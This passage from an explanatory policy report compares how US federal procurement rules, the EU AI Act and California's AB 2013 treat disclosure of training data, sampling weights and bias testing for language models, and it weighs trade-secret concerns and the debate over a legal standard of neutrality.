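Most of these audits need a record of how the training data was weighted, which only the developer has for a closed model. Governments now demand some information about training data and bias, either by law or as a condition of buying a model. None of the main rules in the United States or the European Union specifically requires developers to disclose the weight of each class of data. Some rules cover the sources and amount of data, while others cover how the finished model behaves.

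The sources and sizes of datasets are a poor guide to how heavily each was weighted in training. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of GPT-3's datasets by size, but its sampling weight was 3%.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

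The neutrality principle bars developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor can therefore meet part of the requirement by being open about such judgements, for example by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results.

The order also tells the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose "specific model weights or other sensitive technical data." Model weights here are the model's parameters, not the weights on its training data. The order doesn't define "sensitive technical data," so a developer could argue that the term also covers its training data mixture.

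### What agencies have to request

Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum usually called M-26-04. It covers any language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where agencies are only encouraged to follow it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

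Every vendor has to supply four things: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Only the cards are likely to describe training data. Vought notes that they often summarize the training process and include benchmark scores, but does not require them to list the training data mixture.

An agency that wants more assurance can request further documents. On training, it can ask about:

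- actions during pretraining and post-training that affect how factual the outputs are
- system prompts, content filters and attempts to provoke biased outputs
- training or development that took place outside the United States
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one.

A government buyer can ask vendors for the results of their own bias tests and the methods behind them. As an example of a method, Vought gives paired prompts on political topics, which Anthropic's public test uses.

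A decision to sample encyclopaedias more often might count as an action that affects factuality, so an agency could ask about it. Doubling the weight of one side's political commentary might not count, although it could matter more for neutrality. The expectation is broader for agencies that build their own models, whose documentation should cover how they conducted pretraining and later training.

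Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because a vendor can pick the bias measure after seeing the scores. Asking vendors for their methods helps only if someone at the agency can recognise when a test was chosen because it favours the vendor's model.

Individual departments have since written the memorandum into their own procedures. The Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) made it mandatory department-wide purchasing policy, with its own documentation standards. The Pentagon followed with a memo dated 20 October 2026, which Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The memo gives purchasing staff three templates: one for choosing which documents to require, one for telling vendors what to submit, and one with contract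 language. Staff can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the two principles is mandatory.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many agencies buy software. It issued a first draft of an AI clause in March 2026 and a revised one in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It announced the final version on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations for a whole category of contracts. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

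The final text of the GSA's AI acquisition policy is milder than the drafts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions. The government can still run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor's share of the cost of removing the model is capped at 25% of the affected order.

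Contractors also have to report, within seven days, any change that materially increases the bias of a model's outputs. A new data mixture could trigger this duty, but the report would cover the effect on the outputs, not the change in the data. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, adds that contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods on request. Neither article mentions a duty to document the mixture.

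The clause comes closest to disclosure of sampling weights in its definition of a "Fully Open Model". *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that such a model's parameters, training and data-processing code, and training datasets must be open to public inspection. Anyone with the code and the data could normally work out the sampling weights. The clause doesn't require models to be fully open, but it exempts contractors from passing the rules on foreign control down to the suppliers of models that are. The exemption doesn't cover models for which only the parameters are public.

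### Industry's objections

The GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft, many from companies that sell access to models they did not train. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for a third party's model and urged the GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried instead that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never deal with the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued that its members cannot generally guarantee that a model is neutral or compel its developer to disclose how the model reaches its outputs.

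This objection is strong for training data, because a reseller usually doesn't know the mixture and cannot change it. Vought partly accepts the point in M-26-04, where he tells agencies that the information available depends on how close the vendor is to the original developer. The objection is much weaker for a developer that sells its own model.

The government makes its case as a customer. Trump accepts in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, but argues that it is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to ideological agendas. The GSA replied to the comments that the final clause reduces duplicated work, clarifies contractors' duties and is more commercially workable.

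### The European Union and California

European rules cover the data itself in more detail. The EU's AI Act classes systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to examine the training data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Developers must also describe in the technical documentation where the data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. A developer who reweighted hiring records would have good reason to explain that there, but the Act doesn't specifically require developers to disclose weights.

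These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission also proposed letting more developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. That matters for weighting because developers need to know each person's group to reweigh the data.

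Under separate rules that have applied since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, must publish a summary of their training content using a template from the European Commission. They must list the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but they report the total amount of text only in very broad bands. One band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which covers both GPT-3's 499 billion tokens and a collection 20 times as large.

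The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a more detailed documentation form, which regulators can ask to see. It covers the type, origin and amount of data, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, and any methods used to detect bias in it. A full answer about selection might include the mixture, but a developer could also complete the form by describing its filters without saying how often it sampled the remaining data.

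California's law AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets online. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (ranges are allowed), how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

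The table compares what each rule requires. The Pentagon's guidance applies M-26-04, so it has no separate row.

| Rule | Sources named | Sizes given | Weights given | Bias tests given | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04, basic documents | Only if on the card | Only if on the card | No | Only if on the card | The buying agency |
| M-26-04, further documents | No | No | No | Results and methods, if the agency asks | The buying agency |
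| GSA clause | No stated duty | No stated duty | No stated duty | Methods, on request | The government |
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes | Main characteristics | Not specifically | Examination of the data for bias | Regulators |
| EU, public summary | Main ones | Broad bands | No | No | Anyone |
| EU, code of practice form | Type and origin | Yes | Not specifically | Methods for detecting bias in the data | Regulators, and in part companies that build on the model |
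| California AB 2013 | Yes | Ranges allowed | No | No | Anyone |

The American federal rules focus on a model's outputs, while the public summaries focus on the sources of its training data. Someone outside the company who read both would know roughly what a model was trained on and how it behaves, but not how the developer's choices affected what it learned from that data.

### Should the weights stay confidential?

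Developers have a plausible commercial reason to keep their mixtures secret. A good mixture saves a lot of computation, as DoReMi's did on the Pile, and a competitor who knew the mixture weights could get much of that saving without doing the proxy runs. But the best mixture depends on the data and the size of the model, so a copied one may not work as well elsewhere. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its mixtures in full, though it does not depend on selling models. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft of the GSA clause expressly excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets.

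Another reason to keep weights secret is that people could use them to manipulate a model. Someone planting text would want to know where each sentence counts most, which was Wikipedia in GPT-3. This is a better argument against publishing weights for individual websites than against publishing them for broad classes such as news or code. Developers can also game bias tests by training on the test questions, so the government has a reason to keep some of its questions private.

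Disclosure matters because nobody can tell from a model's outputs whether its slant is deliberate. Suppose one developer collects 10 million left-leaning and 10 million right-leaning articles and samples each left-leaning one twice as often. Another collects 20 million left-leaning and 10 million right-leaning articles and samples them all equally. Both models train on two left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, so they should have about the same slant and test scores. Only the first developer chose that ratio through its weights, and compliance with the American order depends on this kind of intention.

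Even with the weights, an investigator could not tell whether a developer's choices were political without also knowing the reasons for them. The first developer may have favoured those articles only because a quality filter scored them higher, while the second may have chosen what to collect with politics in mind. Developers could give both the weights and their reasons to a regulator or buyer in confidence, which would answer most of the trade-secret objection. European regulators already receive technical documentation on such terms. The public would then have to trust the regulator, which is harder when the dispute is about politics.

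### Neutrality as a legal standard

Supporters of the American order see it as correcting slant that developers introduced on purpose. At the signing, Trump said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in images, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. Someone who shares none of Trump's politics could still regard these as failures of accuracy or equal treatment.

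Critics worry that officials will decide which views count as ideological. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears the phrase could become a pretext for refusing to work with certain companies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final GSA clause leaves some room for political pressure, but much less than the drafts did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was.

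Later versions of the wording are somewhat closer to the critics' position. The order names DEI as an example of an ideological dogma, and its definition of DEI includes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits the reference to DEI, and the GSA removed that reference from its clause between March and June. The order remains in force with its original wording.

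Choosing a target remains difficult even with narrower wording. Truth-seeking implies a fairly clear answer when a user asks what share of nurses are women, but not when a user asks for a story about a nurse, where matching the workforce and using each sex equally are both defensible. The two principles can also conflict on political questions, because treating both sides alike may misrepresent the evidence when one side has more of it.

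The same dispute would arise over reweighing the hiring records from the classifier example so that men and women had equal hiring rates. A European regulator might regard this as an appropriate measure against bias. The American order lists both "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" and "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as faults, so one official could see the weights as removing discrimination and another could see them as manipulating representation. If a vendor reweighted a language model's training data this way to comply with European law, an American agency could find out by asking about changes made for foreign governments.
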